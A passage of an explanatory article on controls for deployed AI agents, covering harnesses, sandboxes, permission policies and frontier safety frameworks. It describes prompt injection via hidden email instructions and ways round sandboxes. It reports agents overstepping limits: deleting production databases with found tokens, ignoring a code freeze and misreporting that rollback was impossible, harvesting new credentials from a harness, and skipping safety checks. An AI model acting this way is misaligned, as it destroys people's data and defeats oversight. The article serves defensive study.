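# Safety controls on deployed AI agents, and how they extend safety frameworks written for models

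## What is an AI agent, and what do safety frameworks for models require?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps on someone's behalf. A language model alone takes in and produces text, but with tools it can search the web, run code, read a mailbox or pay a bill, and it can work for hours without a person directing each step. The companies that run agents therefore put controls around them, such as permissions, isolated computing environments, human approval for risky actions, monitoring and a way to shut the agent down. The companies that train the most capable models also publish safety frameworks, which are policies that tie safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic published the first of these in September 2023, when language models were little more than chat interfaces, according to Anthropic (2026). Agents have since become common,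 and it is an open question how well policies first written for chat models fit them.

### How an agent works

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. This covers chat assistants that can execute code, agents that browse the open web, coding agents that work in a programmer's own environment, and systems in which one agent assigns sub-tasks to others.

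Every AI agent has a model and a harness, which is the software around the model that passes it prompts, runs its tool calls and keeps its memory. For example, a user might tell an email agent to find last month's invoice from a supplier and forward it to the accounts department. The harness first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a list of the available tools and anything the agent has stored from earlier work. The model responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text containing the name of a tool (say, mailbox search) and the values to fill in (the supplier's name and the month). The search doesn't happen until the harness checks the call against any rules it has and runs it with the user's login. The harness then adds the result, perhaps three emails, to the text the model has already processed and runs the model again. The model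 now produces a call to forward one of the emails. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call, or until the harness stops it. The sequence of reasoning, actions and results is called the agent's trajectory.

The model can act only through the harness, so whoever operates the harness can log, delay or refuse an action before it happens. It is harder to secure what the model receives. The three emails reach the model as text, in the same stream as the user's request, and nothing in that stream reliably separates material to read from instructions to follow. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent follows them. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions to gather sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Chat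 models were also vulnerable to prompt injection, but in a chat model the result is a bad answer, whereas an agent may send the messages. If the harness also saves the hidden instructions to memory, the agent can keep acting on them long after the original email is gone.

The amount of damage depends on the agent's affordances, meaning anything it can reach or do in a given deployment, including its tools, data, credentials, network connections and money. The Forum compares the same injection on the same model in two settings. In a tightly closed environment with a few narrow tools, the injection has limited effect. In an agent with broad access to files and stored passwords, it could lead to stolen data or unauthorised changes to other systems.

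### Where a control can sit

The Forum sorts the parts of an agent into four layers, and the malicious email example shows what a control in each layer could do.

The first layer of control is the model, which developers can train to prioritize security in its reasoning. Some also train it to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's and user's instructions above any in a stranger's email. If the training works, the model can read a planted request to forward something without making the call to forward it. The second layer consists of system-level guardrails and choices of architecture. The main one is the sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts the files, network and processes a program can reach. Guardrails also include classifiers, programs that check incoming or outgoing text and flag likely attacks. The third layer is the harness, where the operator can record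 every call and hold a forwarding request until the user confirms it. The last layer is the tools. If a mail tool can read and draft messages but not send them, an attacker can't use it to send anything. Because a tool's output goes straight into the model's context, a compromised tool can also inject instructions, so some developers steer users towards directories of vetted tools.

An agent-level control is a safeguard on what a deployed agent can reach or do, rather than one trained into the model. In the Forum's scheme, agent-level controls fall in the three outer layers, but the borders between those layers are loose. The Forum discusses classifiers under system guardrails but puts very similar detectors, which inspect an agent's reasoning for signs of injection, under the harness. The scheme is most useful as a checklist of places to look for safeguards, and it matters in practice because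 developers, deployers, tool providers and users each control different layers.

How a control fails arguably matters more than where it is placed. A deterministic control enforces a rule whatever the model outputs. If the network policy blocks every address outside the company, the agent cannot send data to an attacker's server, even if a malicious email persuades the model to try. A probabilistic control can fail because it depends on detecting an attack or on how the model tends to behave. For example, a classifier scores how likely a message is to be an attack, and training makes a model likely to ignore a planted instruction but doesn't guarantee that it will.

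Even with a low miss rate, a classifier may eventually let an attack through, because attackers can try again. If it catches 99 of every 100 malicious emails and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* emails gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% for 100 emails. Real attempts are not independent. A hundred copies of one email may all fail in the same way, while an attacker who learns from each failure will have a better chance than the formula gives. The miss rate for a single email is a poor guide to the risk over a month. The Forum therefore advises against relying on detection alone and recommends limits on tools and actions that sit outside the model's reasoning, where no wording in an email can override them.

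Deterministic controls also have a weakness, because they enforce only the rules someone thought to write down. A rule that lets the agent send mail only to the accounts department will stop the theft in the Forum's example, but it won't stop the agent from sending accounts the wrong file. Someone also has to implement the rule correctly, and a strict rule makes the agent less useful. For example, an agent that may write only to known addresses cannot answer a new customer. The Forum acknowledges that deterministic controls alone may not strike an acceptable balance between security and utility, and suggests adding probabilistic ones.

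An approval gate holds an action until a person or an automated reviewer approves it. The harness can enforce the pause every time, but the decision to approve is a judgement, and the Forum raises the possibility that users who click through such requests create only an illusion of oversight.

### Safeguards that depend on what a model can do

In the email example, the user is the victim, and the danger comes from a stranger's message or from the agent misreading a harmless request. The Forum treats this separately from malicious users who employ agents to mount cyberattacks. Safety frameworks first addressed a problem much closer to malicious use, but with harm on a far larger scale. The original worry was that a model might become able to help someone do something catastrophic, and that this might happen too quickly for anyone to prepare.

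In 2023, Anthropic adopted conditional, or "if-then", commitments. If a model exceeds a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold, then stricter safeguards must be in place. A company can set the threshold before a dangerous model exists and then test each new model against it.

Biological weapons are the standard example. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic commits to maintaining a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for these models. Classifiers screen users' inputs and the model's outputs and block dangerous content, though trusted users can get exemptions. Staff and outside researchers, some of them working for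 bounties, look for jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards). Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the classifiers.

A higher threshold, for novel weapons, applies to a model that could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom a well-funded weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. At that level, Anthropic recommends that safeguards across the industry hold up even against teams with substantial money and staff.

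Establishing whether a model has crossed such a line has proved difficult. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial that the company supported gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. In such cases, Anthropic has applied the safeguards as a precaution. That seems right when a test cannot rule out danger, but it means that the company must often use judgement to decide whether the "if" condition in the commitment has been met, although the wording suggests a measurement.

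The "then" part of these commitments has also softened. Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3, released in February 2026, separated what the company plans to do regardless of others from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the world may end up less safe. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from a research centre on AI governance, concludes that, on balance, it is better for a company to be candid about its constraints than to make commitments it would not keep. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

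Three frameworks dominate the field. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest version on a page updated on 2 December.

The current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is version 2, from April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes its two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and needs sufficient safeguards during development too. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI told reporters in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds and because an unreleased OpenAI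 model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it classed Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Its thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines them as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. The April update added Tracked Capability Levels to catch less extreme risks earlier. Google appears to have revised the framework again since. In September, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported new tracked levels for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with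 tighter security for three types of capability.

All three frameworks begin with a question about a model, such as whether it could help a science graduate make a weapon. At least in principle, that question has one answer for every product built on the model, until the developer adds safeguards. Whether an agent can forward a user's private mail depends on whether someone has connected it to a mailbox. The developer assesses the model against capability thresholds, but permissions belong to each deployment and are often set by a customer, who can grant or revoke them in seconds without changing what the model is able to do.

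A model's capability cannot be completely separated from its access. The Critical finding in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* is that the model can discover and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems "with the right tools and access", so it already assumes the model has some of both. Anthropic heads its list "capability or usage threshold", and one entry depends partly on how much access AI systems have to sensitive assets. Even so, a capability finding concerns what a model could do with generous access, and does not establish how much access any particular agent has.

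## Why can an agent do harm when its model is below every danger threshold?

Deleting a company's database takes one command and no special expertise, so an agent with the right password can do it even if its model knows nothing useful about weapons. Developers wrote their capability thresholds with weapons and similar catastrophic risks in mind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. A lost customer database or a leaked mailbox falls far short of that but can still ruin a small business.

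A model below every danger threshold lacks certain rare abilities, so Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats it as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. But an agent needs only common abilities to do ordinary damage, and it would be useless without them. It may have to delete files to tidy a folder, or send mail to answer customers. Whether these abilities do damage depends on the deployment, so an agent may be unsafe even if its model is below every threshold.

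Experiments with weak models give the clearest evidence that an agent needs little ability to do ordinary damage. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, connected six small, freely downloadable models to the databases of an imaginary shop. Most tasks contained a hazard that the models were not warned about, such as an order to free up disk space at once. With the databases in their default configuration, 3.0% to 16.8% of trials ended in a permanent loss of protected records, depending on the model. These are not everyday accident rates, because the tasks were deliberately risky, and in more than half of the trials with losses, only a backup copy of one table was lost. But the models were far weaker than those for which companies write safety frameworks.

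The harm an agent can do depends on its model's capability, what its tools and access allow it to do, its tendency to overstep what the user wanted, and whether anyone can undo its actions. These factors roughly multiply. An agent with no access to the live database cannot delete it, however careless the model, and a deletion that someone can reverse the next morning does little harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records of events disclosed since 2022, similarly treats agent failures as failures of a whole system, in which the model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools, untrusted content and delegated authority.

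### How often agents overstep

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured coding agents' tendency to overstep on harmless requests. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to quickly tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth looks old but holds the only copy of the live system's passwords. A cautious agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Three of the four coding products in the comparison destroyed the password file.

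In about 7,500 runs across 500 scenarios, agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs under the three products with permissive harnesses, and in 0.2% to 4.5% under the one that asks before continuing. The rate for a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness. So the tendency to overstep depends partly on the harness, and testing the model alone would miss much of it. The benchmark includes only scenarios in which a careless agent would do more damage than a careful one, so these percentages do not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

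User complaints provide evidence about ordinary work. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 problem reports about AI coding tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and confirmed 547 safety failures. They rated 326 as high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss. In one case, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. Without warning, the agent chose a database built for large companies at $375 a month. Six months later the developer received a $2,400 bill for a set-up that should have cost about $30. The study shows which failures occur and how bad they get, but not how likely they are, because nobody knows how many tasks went well over the same period.

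### Three deleted databases

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database (the live data customers rely on) of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, an environment for trying out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database and its backups. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars.

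PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Crane blames Railway for offering no narrower kind. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that it did offer tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment. The company concedes, though, that its set-up process made the broad token the easiest to choose. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to that environment might still have allowed the deletion. A token limited to particular operations, which Crane asks for, would have been a surer remedy, as would a sandbox in which the agent could not read the token.

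Written rules did not prevent the deletion. The agent said its instructions forbade destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not strictly cover it, although its purpose plainly did. Crane emphasizes the agent's written "confession" that it had guessed and broken its rules. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model asked to explain a mistake will usually produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

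A delay on deletion would have saved the data whatever the agent did. Railway's dashboard already held deleted storage volumes for 48 hours, but its programming interface, which the agent used, deleted them at once. Railway later recovered the database and extended the delay to the interface. The safeguards that Anthropic attaches to a weapons threshold would not have prevented the deletion, whether or not Claude Opus 4.6 had reached one, because they screen for weapons content and protect the model's weights.

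In the earlier case, an agent disobeyed an instruction more directly. In July 2025, SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, an online programming platform. SaaStr had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes anything, and had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands that deleted records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It then wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible.

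The agent could reach the live records because Replit used one database for both development and real customers. Replit later separated the two and confined the agent to the development copy by default, which SaaStr believes would have prevented the loss. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible, in a statement reported by Fortune (2025). SaaStr also found that Replit had no way to enforce a code freeze, so the freeze was only a request to the model.

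An agent can also destroy data without clearly overstepping. In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a new website to Amazon's cloud. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud services according to a file listing what exists, and that file was out of date. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* records that the agent ran Terraform's destroy command and removed the live database and automatic snapshots of a different site, the course platform DataTalks.Club, putting two and a half years of data at risk. Fortune (2026) traced the accident to a set-up mistake on a new laptop, which left the software with wrong information about what existed and what was safe to delete. Given the same information, a more obedient model might also have deleted the data.

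Kaya and colleagues point out that in all three accidents, the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach. That involved some luck. DataTalks.Club got its data back a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally, and PocketOS did not know for more than 30 hours whether its data could be recovered. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files, found that 40% of the cases with a known outcome were partly or wholly unrecoverable.

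Kaya and colleagues' experiment suggests that being able to undo mistakes can matter about as much as the choice of model. Apache Cassandra, a database that by default takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, permanently lost protected records in none of 432 trials. MySQL and SQLite permanently lost them in 15% of trials. MySQL might do better in practice, because the researchers had cleared a change log that could have helped rebuild the data.

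### How small error rates add up

An agent may take hundreds or thousands of actions in one task. If each action has the same independent chance *p* of causing a harmful error, the chance of at least one such error in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The same formula gives the chance that at least one of *n* malicious emails gets past a classifier, where *p* is the chance that each one does.

Suppose the chance of a harmful error is 0.1% per action, a figure chosen for illustration. Over ten actions, the chance of at least one such error is about 1%. Over 1,000 actions, with the same model and permissions, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To reduce the risk of the longer task to 1%, the error rate per action would have to fall to about one in 100,000. A model that is reliable enough for short tasks can therefore be too unreliable for long ones without crossing any capability threshold.

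The independence assumption leaves out several factors, including the tendency of errors to come in clusters. Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and may make matters worse while trying to repair the damage. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) makes the same point about agents that repair failing computer services. If harmful errors come in runs of ten and the average rate is still 0.1%, a run starts at only one action in 10,000, and the chance that a 1,000-action task contains any error falls to about 10%. But a task that goes wrong contains about ten harmful errors. At the same average error rate, clustering therefore means that fewer tasks fail than the simple formula predicts, but the failures are worse.

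The formula also treats every action as equally risky, but most actions cannot destroy anything. If 990 of the 1,000 actions only read files and the other ten carry all the risk, the same average gives each of those ten a 10% chance of causing harm. The chance of harm for the whole task is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, almost the same as before. But when risk is concentrated this way, an operator who can identify the ten risky actions can block them or hold them for approval and leave the rest alone. In the PocketOS and Replit accidents, the danger came after something unexpected, a failed credential in one and empty query results in the other, so the number of steps may be a poor guide to where the risk lies.

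Agents can also catch their own errors. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, a survey of agent research (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), describes early agents as fragile because one unrecovered error could derail a task, and newer systems as able to monitor their progress and recover from failures. Recovery helps when a later test exposes a bug, but much less when the agent has deleted a backup or sent an email, so a long task is safest where its errors are reversible.

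### Do tests with tools close the gap?

Developers can reply that they already test models with the tools an agent would use. Google says it tries to give models suitable scaffolding (the tools and software that turn a model into an agent), computing time and other aids, so that its tests also cover the systems people are likely to build. When it identifies risks, it also considers how models tend to behave and what their surroundings allow them to do. Testing with tools matters because some abilities appear only when a model can act. For example, the models that broke into outside companies during safety tests in 2026 needed tools to do it.

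But these tests measure how much the model can do with tools that the tester supplies, so they could not have revealed that PocketOS had left a powerful token in an unrelated file. A developer can also consider propensities in general without measuring them for each deployment. Under its rules for accepting risk, Google considers evidence about a model's propensities once the model has reached one of the levels for AI research or misalignment. If the model has reached no level at all, Google deems the risk acceptable based on capability alone.

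The frameworks also deliberately leave ordinary harms to other policies. Google says its framework complements wider safety practices that deal with other risks. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025, leaving it to the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and to limits on political uses of its products. OpenAI listed long-range autonomy, the ability most relevant to long tasks, only as a research category, for which it was still developing threat models and tests.

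This division of labour is sensible, because every useful coding model would cross a threshold for being able to delete a database, so the threshold would not distinguish one from another. But it means that "acceptable for deployment" is not a judgement on a customer's own agent. A developer's other policies can shape how a model behaves and what people may use it for, but they do not set the permissions on a token that one company issues and another stores. Testing a model with tools does little to address accidents like those at PocketOS and SaaStr, and the other policies help only if someone applies them to the particular deployment.

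How severe the harm is also depends on the agent's access. An agent that can delete only one small company's storage volume causes a loss limited to that company. If the same model made the same mistake with administrator rights over a large cloud provider, the loss could be vastly greater. Harm can also add up across many incidents. OpenAI's $1 billion mark applies to a single incident, so a thousand separate accidents costing $1 million each would not meet it.

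## What decides which data and tools an agent can reach?

A permission policy sets which tools an agent may call, with which data and for how long. Someone has to write the rules, software has to turn them into a form it can check, and some component has to block the calls that break them. PocketOS meant its access token only for changing web domains, but that limit wasn't recorded anywhere Railway's software could check, so Railway's interface treated the deletion as valid.

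### From a user's wishes to a blocked call

An agent's policy may combine defaults chosen by the company that makes the agent, tighter limits set by an administrator for a whole organisation, and users' own choices. Few rules suit everyone. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a product that will send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule stops a traveller from using the product to book through a small specialist agency, and it doesn't protect one who never wants to share a passport number. The paper surveys 21 proposed systems that let individual users shape the rules, all but one of them from research papers. It sorts them by how users specify a policy, how software turns what users provide into internal rules, and how it enforces those rules.

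Suppose a user tells an email agent to forward last month's invoice to the accounts department. In some systems the user specifies nothing beyond that request. Others accept a rule in ordinary language, a choice from a menu such as "always", "once" or "never", a structured rule listing permitted addresses, or even a program that the user has written. A few use security labels, which mark data and tools as private or public so that software can stop private data from reaching a public tool. (CaMeL, a research design against prompt injection, also tracks where data came from, but it applies one policy to all users.)

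The internal policy may be exactly what the user wrote, or ordinary software may translate the user's words into it. In four of the 21 systems, a language model turns the user's words into rules, and in seven, a model predicts the policy from the request or its context. For the invoice, a model might infer that the agent needs only to search the mailbox, read messages from one supplier and forward one of them to accounts.

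Each call must then be checked against the policy. The weakest designs omit this check and rely on the agent to comply. In other designs, a second model judges the call, a model writes code to check it, the user decides each time, or ordinary software makes the comparison. Michael and Roesner count only the last two as deterministic. They exclude model-written checking code because the model may write it differently each time and an injected instruction could influence it.

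When a model predicts an agent's access rules from the user's request, those rules can be wrong before any tool call is checked. If the model wrongly infers that "sort out my invoices" includes deleting the old ones, the ordinary software that enforces the rules will allow every deletion.

### The same rule inside and outside the model

A Claude Code user can forbid an action by instructing the agent or by writing a deny rule. For example, the user can tell the agent not to push, which means not to upload its changes to the shared copy of the code. By default, a second model called the classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions, and it treats the user's instruction as a reason to block a push. But the classifier reads the instruction from the conversation at each check, not from a stored rule, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that the instruction can disappear when the software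 condenses a long conversation. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which is a line in a settings file that the harness checks before an action runs. The rule applies in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts.

A deny rule is more reliable than an instruction because it works regardless of what the model has read, remembered or concluded. No such rule enforced SaaStr's code freeze. A single rule blocking writes to the live database would have held whether or not the model understood the order.

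Deny rules can also fail, because they match commands as written and there is often another way to write a command. Anthropic acknowledges that in one configuration, where Claude writes code that calls its tools, Claude can run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) in forms the rules don't match. A rule outside the model is strongest at a point that every route to the resource must pass through. For example, the service that hosts the shared code can close this gap for pushes by protecting a branch, because every push has to reach that service, whatever command started it.

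### What a sandbox restricts

The operating system can control an agent's access to files, processes and network connections on one computer. When an agent runs a command in a sandbox, the operating system checks attempts to open files or make connections. Any program the command starts inherits the same limits, so a script can't avoid them by calling another script. Outgoing traffic usually passes through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox. Claude Code's proxy compares the requested site's name with a list of approved domains.

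Anthropic explains that file limits and network limits depend on each other. A hijacked agent with no network limits could send out the user's SSH keys, which give login access to other computers. If the agent had network limits but no file limits, it could alter a program that later runs outside the sandbox and reach the network that way.

Even together, these controls leave gaps. As of May 2026, Claude Code's proxy did not decrypt traffic, so it could not inspect what an agent sent to an approved site. Approving a site as broad as GitHub gives a hijacked agent somewhere to publish stolen data, and some techniques disguise a connection to a forbidden site as a connection to an approved one. A careless exception can also make the sandbox ineffective. For example, an agent that is allowed to access the control channel of Docker, a program that runs other isolated environments, can effectively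 take over the host computer.

### Defaults in two coding agents

OpenAI and Anthropic set different defaults for their coding agents. OpenAI's Codex runs commands in a sandbox and asks the user before going beyond it, according to the company's *Agent approvals & security*. Anthropic's Claude Code leaves its sandbox off and relies first on the classifier. The table gives the defaults for work on a user's own computer.

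| | Codex (June 2026) | Claude Code (October–November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around shell commands | On | Off, but the user can turn it on |
| Editing files in the project folder | Needs no approval, except in protected folders such as the one with the version history | Needs no approval, except at protected paths |
| Network access for shell commands | Off; the agent must ask | No fixed limit; the classifier reviews the command |
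| Who reviews riskier actions | The user, who can hand the job to a reviewer agent | The classifier, unless the user switches to manual approval |

Suppose a project's test suite contains malicious code. If Codex runs the tests under its default settings, the operating system stops the code from sending anything out. In Claude Code, the classifier receives what looks like a routine test command and would probably approve it, and the malicious code would then run with the user's own access to files and the network. Codex's advantage shrinks once a user needs the network, for example to install software, because the basic setting that turns on network access leaves it unrestricted unless the user also configures a proxy.

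Turning on Claude Code's sandbox restricts only shell commands. The agent's built-in file and web tools run outside it, and so do local MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to other tools and services. The agent can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and under the default settings the classifier decides whether to allow it. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it. Organisations can turn off both fallbacks. To put everything inside one boundary, they can run the entire program in a container or virtual machine.

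OpenAI applies stricter rules to its own staff than its product imposes on customers. Staff must run Codex inside the sandbox. OpenAI allows connections to expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

### Research designs and commercial products

Michael and Roesner found a wide gap between what researchers propose and what companies sell. Of the 21 systems they surveyed, 11 base their policies on a formal method, such as a typed language that rejects badly formed rules, and 12 enforce policies deterministically. In May and June 2026, they also tried five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork (which works on files on the user's computer), Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They report almost no use of formal methods in these products, and almost no deterministic enforcement other than asking the user, which is its most laborious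 form. The main alternative was a reviewing model that users could only partly inspect and control.

By contrast, most of the products offered continuous user control, which lets users change or withdraw a permission after granting it. Only six of the research systems clearly did, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions.

The products' controls were sometimes weaker than they looked. Claude was set to ask before drafting an email, but the researchers saw it create a draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that the action needed no approval. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. In Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to withdraw an existing session's access to a folder, short of uninstalling the app. Reopening an old session also restored its permissions. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its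 remote browser and opened Gmail without asking, although chat mode needed permission to do so.

The gap in enforcement is probably somewhat narrower than the survey suggests. The products are closed-source, so the researchers could not see the rules behind the menus. They also classify Codex's enforcement as user prompts and model review, omitting its deterministic sandbox. The research systems are not ready for industry to copy either, because none has a formally verified enforcement mechanism, and an error in the checking code could defeat a well-written policy. Michael and Roesner conclude that no system fully combines low effort for users, formal policies and deterministic enforcement, although they list one, FORGE, under all three.

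### Least privilege and the agent's own identity

Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The research system MiniScope treats limiting access to what the task needs as an optimisation problem, and searches for the smallest set of permissions that covers the task. In a simple version of this problem, each available permission *i* has a weight *wᵢ* for how much it exposes, and a variable *xᵢ* that is 1 if the agent gets it and 0 otherwise. The software minimises the sum of *wᵢxᵢ*, on the condition that each call the task needs is covered by at least one granted permission.

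For the invoice, a mail service might offer "read mail" with a weight of 2, "send mail" with a weight of 3 and "full control" with a weight of 10. Reading and sending together cover the task with a total weight of 5, so the software chooses them over full control. But "read mail" still exposes the entire inbox to handle one invoice. The software can't choose permissions narrower than those the service offers, which was also Crane's complaint about Railway's tokens.

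It is unwise to let an agent decide what access it needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and auto mode's classifier blocked it.

An agent can act either under its user's login or under its own identity. Under the user's login, it can reach everything the user can, and if the log records only the account name, no one can tell from it which actions were the agent's and which were the user's. If the agent has its own identity, an administrator can limit or cancel its access without changing anyone else's. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the usual identity systems fit agents poorly because they were designed for predictable software and a single authenticated party, either a person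 or a machine. An agent, however, may choose different services from one run to the next while acting for several people.

Least privilege also means limiting how long access lasts. A thief can use a short-lived credential only until it expires, and access granted for one task ends with that task. In Codex's cloud version, a setup phase can use passwords and the network to install software, but the system removes the configured secrets before the agent starts work. The Forum also describes controls that let users give an agent one-time access to sensitive information, and a "logged out" mode in which the agent browses without the user's credentials.

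### An agent that repairs cloud services

Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft product that investigates and repairs faults in cloud services, so it needs access to live systems. After running it for a year, Microsoft published *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (2026), which describes how the company moved control from the model to the surrounding software. Four incidents, none involving an attacker, prompted the change.

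In the first case, the agent's temporary GitHub token expired during a test. The agent could read the file system that held the harness, so it studied the harness's source code, worked out the login procedure and prompted a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens for later use. In the second case, the agent needed to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded the picture to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. The picture was a test image, but it could have contained customer data.

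In the third incident, a customer had left a password or similar credential in a code repository. The agent repeated the credential in its investigation report and stored it in memory with a reminder that it was off limits. In the last incident, the agent was supposed to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. A logging service failed after the third check. The agent matched the situation to an earlier case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead.

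Microsoft's first change was to separate the harness from the code that the model writes. The reasoning loop and the harness stay in a trusted environment, while the model's code runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. (Containers, the lighter alternative, share the host's kernel.) Inside the microVM, the agent can inspect files and start programs, but it cannot read or alter the software that governs it. The network boundary is also outside the microVM. In the design that Microsoft describes, it blocks every unapproved destination, so an agent that tries to upload a screenshot to one will fail.

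Programs in the microVM still have to log in to other services, but the agent could reach any credential stored in the microVM. Microsoft therefore gives them a handle, a string that works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. When a request leaves the microVM, a proxy checks those conditions and replaces the handle with a real, short-lived credential. If PocketOS had stored such a handle, valid only for a domain change, its agent could not have used it to delete the database. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a similar proxy in Claude Code's web version, which adds the real token only after checking that the agent is pushing to the configured branch.

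Handles do not help when a secret arrives as ordinary data, as the customer's credential did. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model receives it, but it can remove only the secrets it recognises. The shutdown is even harder to prevent by limiting access, because the agent was using authority it was supposed to have. Microsoft's current rule lets the agent read without asking, requires human approval for every change and blocks deletions. The company is also building a separate guard that scores a proposed action by the operation, its target and the evidence for it.

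People who share an agent may have different access rights. If the agent uses its own broad authority for everyone, a junior employee can ask it to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Under Microsoft's approach, the environment may narrow the authority of the person asking, but the agent may never widen it. The person's role determines which tools the software loads, which memory the agent can read or change, and which credentials the proxy may supply.

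Microsoft gives no figures on how often the agent went wrong before or after these changes, so its account is better evidence that the design is feasible than of how well it works. Microsoft also reports gaps that it has since closed. One let the agent carry out a blocked action through a different tool. Another let an MCP server expand what it did, without notice, after Microsoft had connected it.

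Customers may not get all of this by default. The article describes a network boundary that denies traffic by default, but Microsoft's network guide lists "Unrestricted" as the default mode and recommends a stricter one for production. The Microsoft security overview calls credential theft "structurally impossible", but it also describes a step in which the tool's process, inside the microVM, receives a short-lived token. The person who sets up the agent also needs very broad rights over the cloud account. Microsoft advises customers to limit the agent's identity after setup to read-only access for investigations, with write access only where they have approved repairs.

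The agent's access can also expand while it works. If its own identity lacks permission for an operation, it can ask the user to approve the action and then run it with the user's credentials. The software doesn't keep those credentials afterwards, but the user's permissions set the limit for that operation. An administrator who approves carelessly can therefore let the agent bypass many of the restrictions placed on its own identity.

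### When an agent delegates to another

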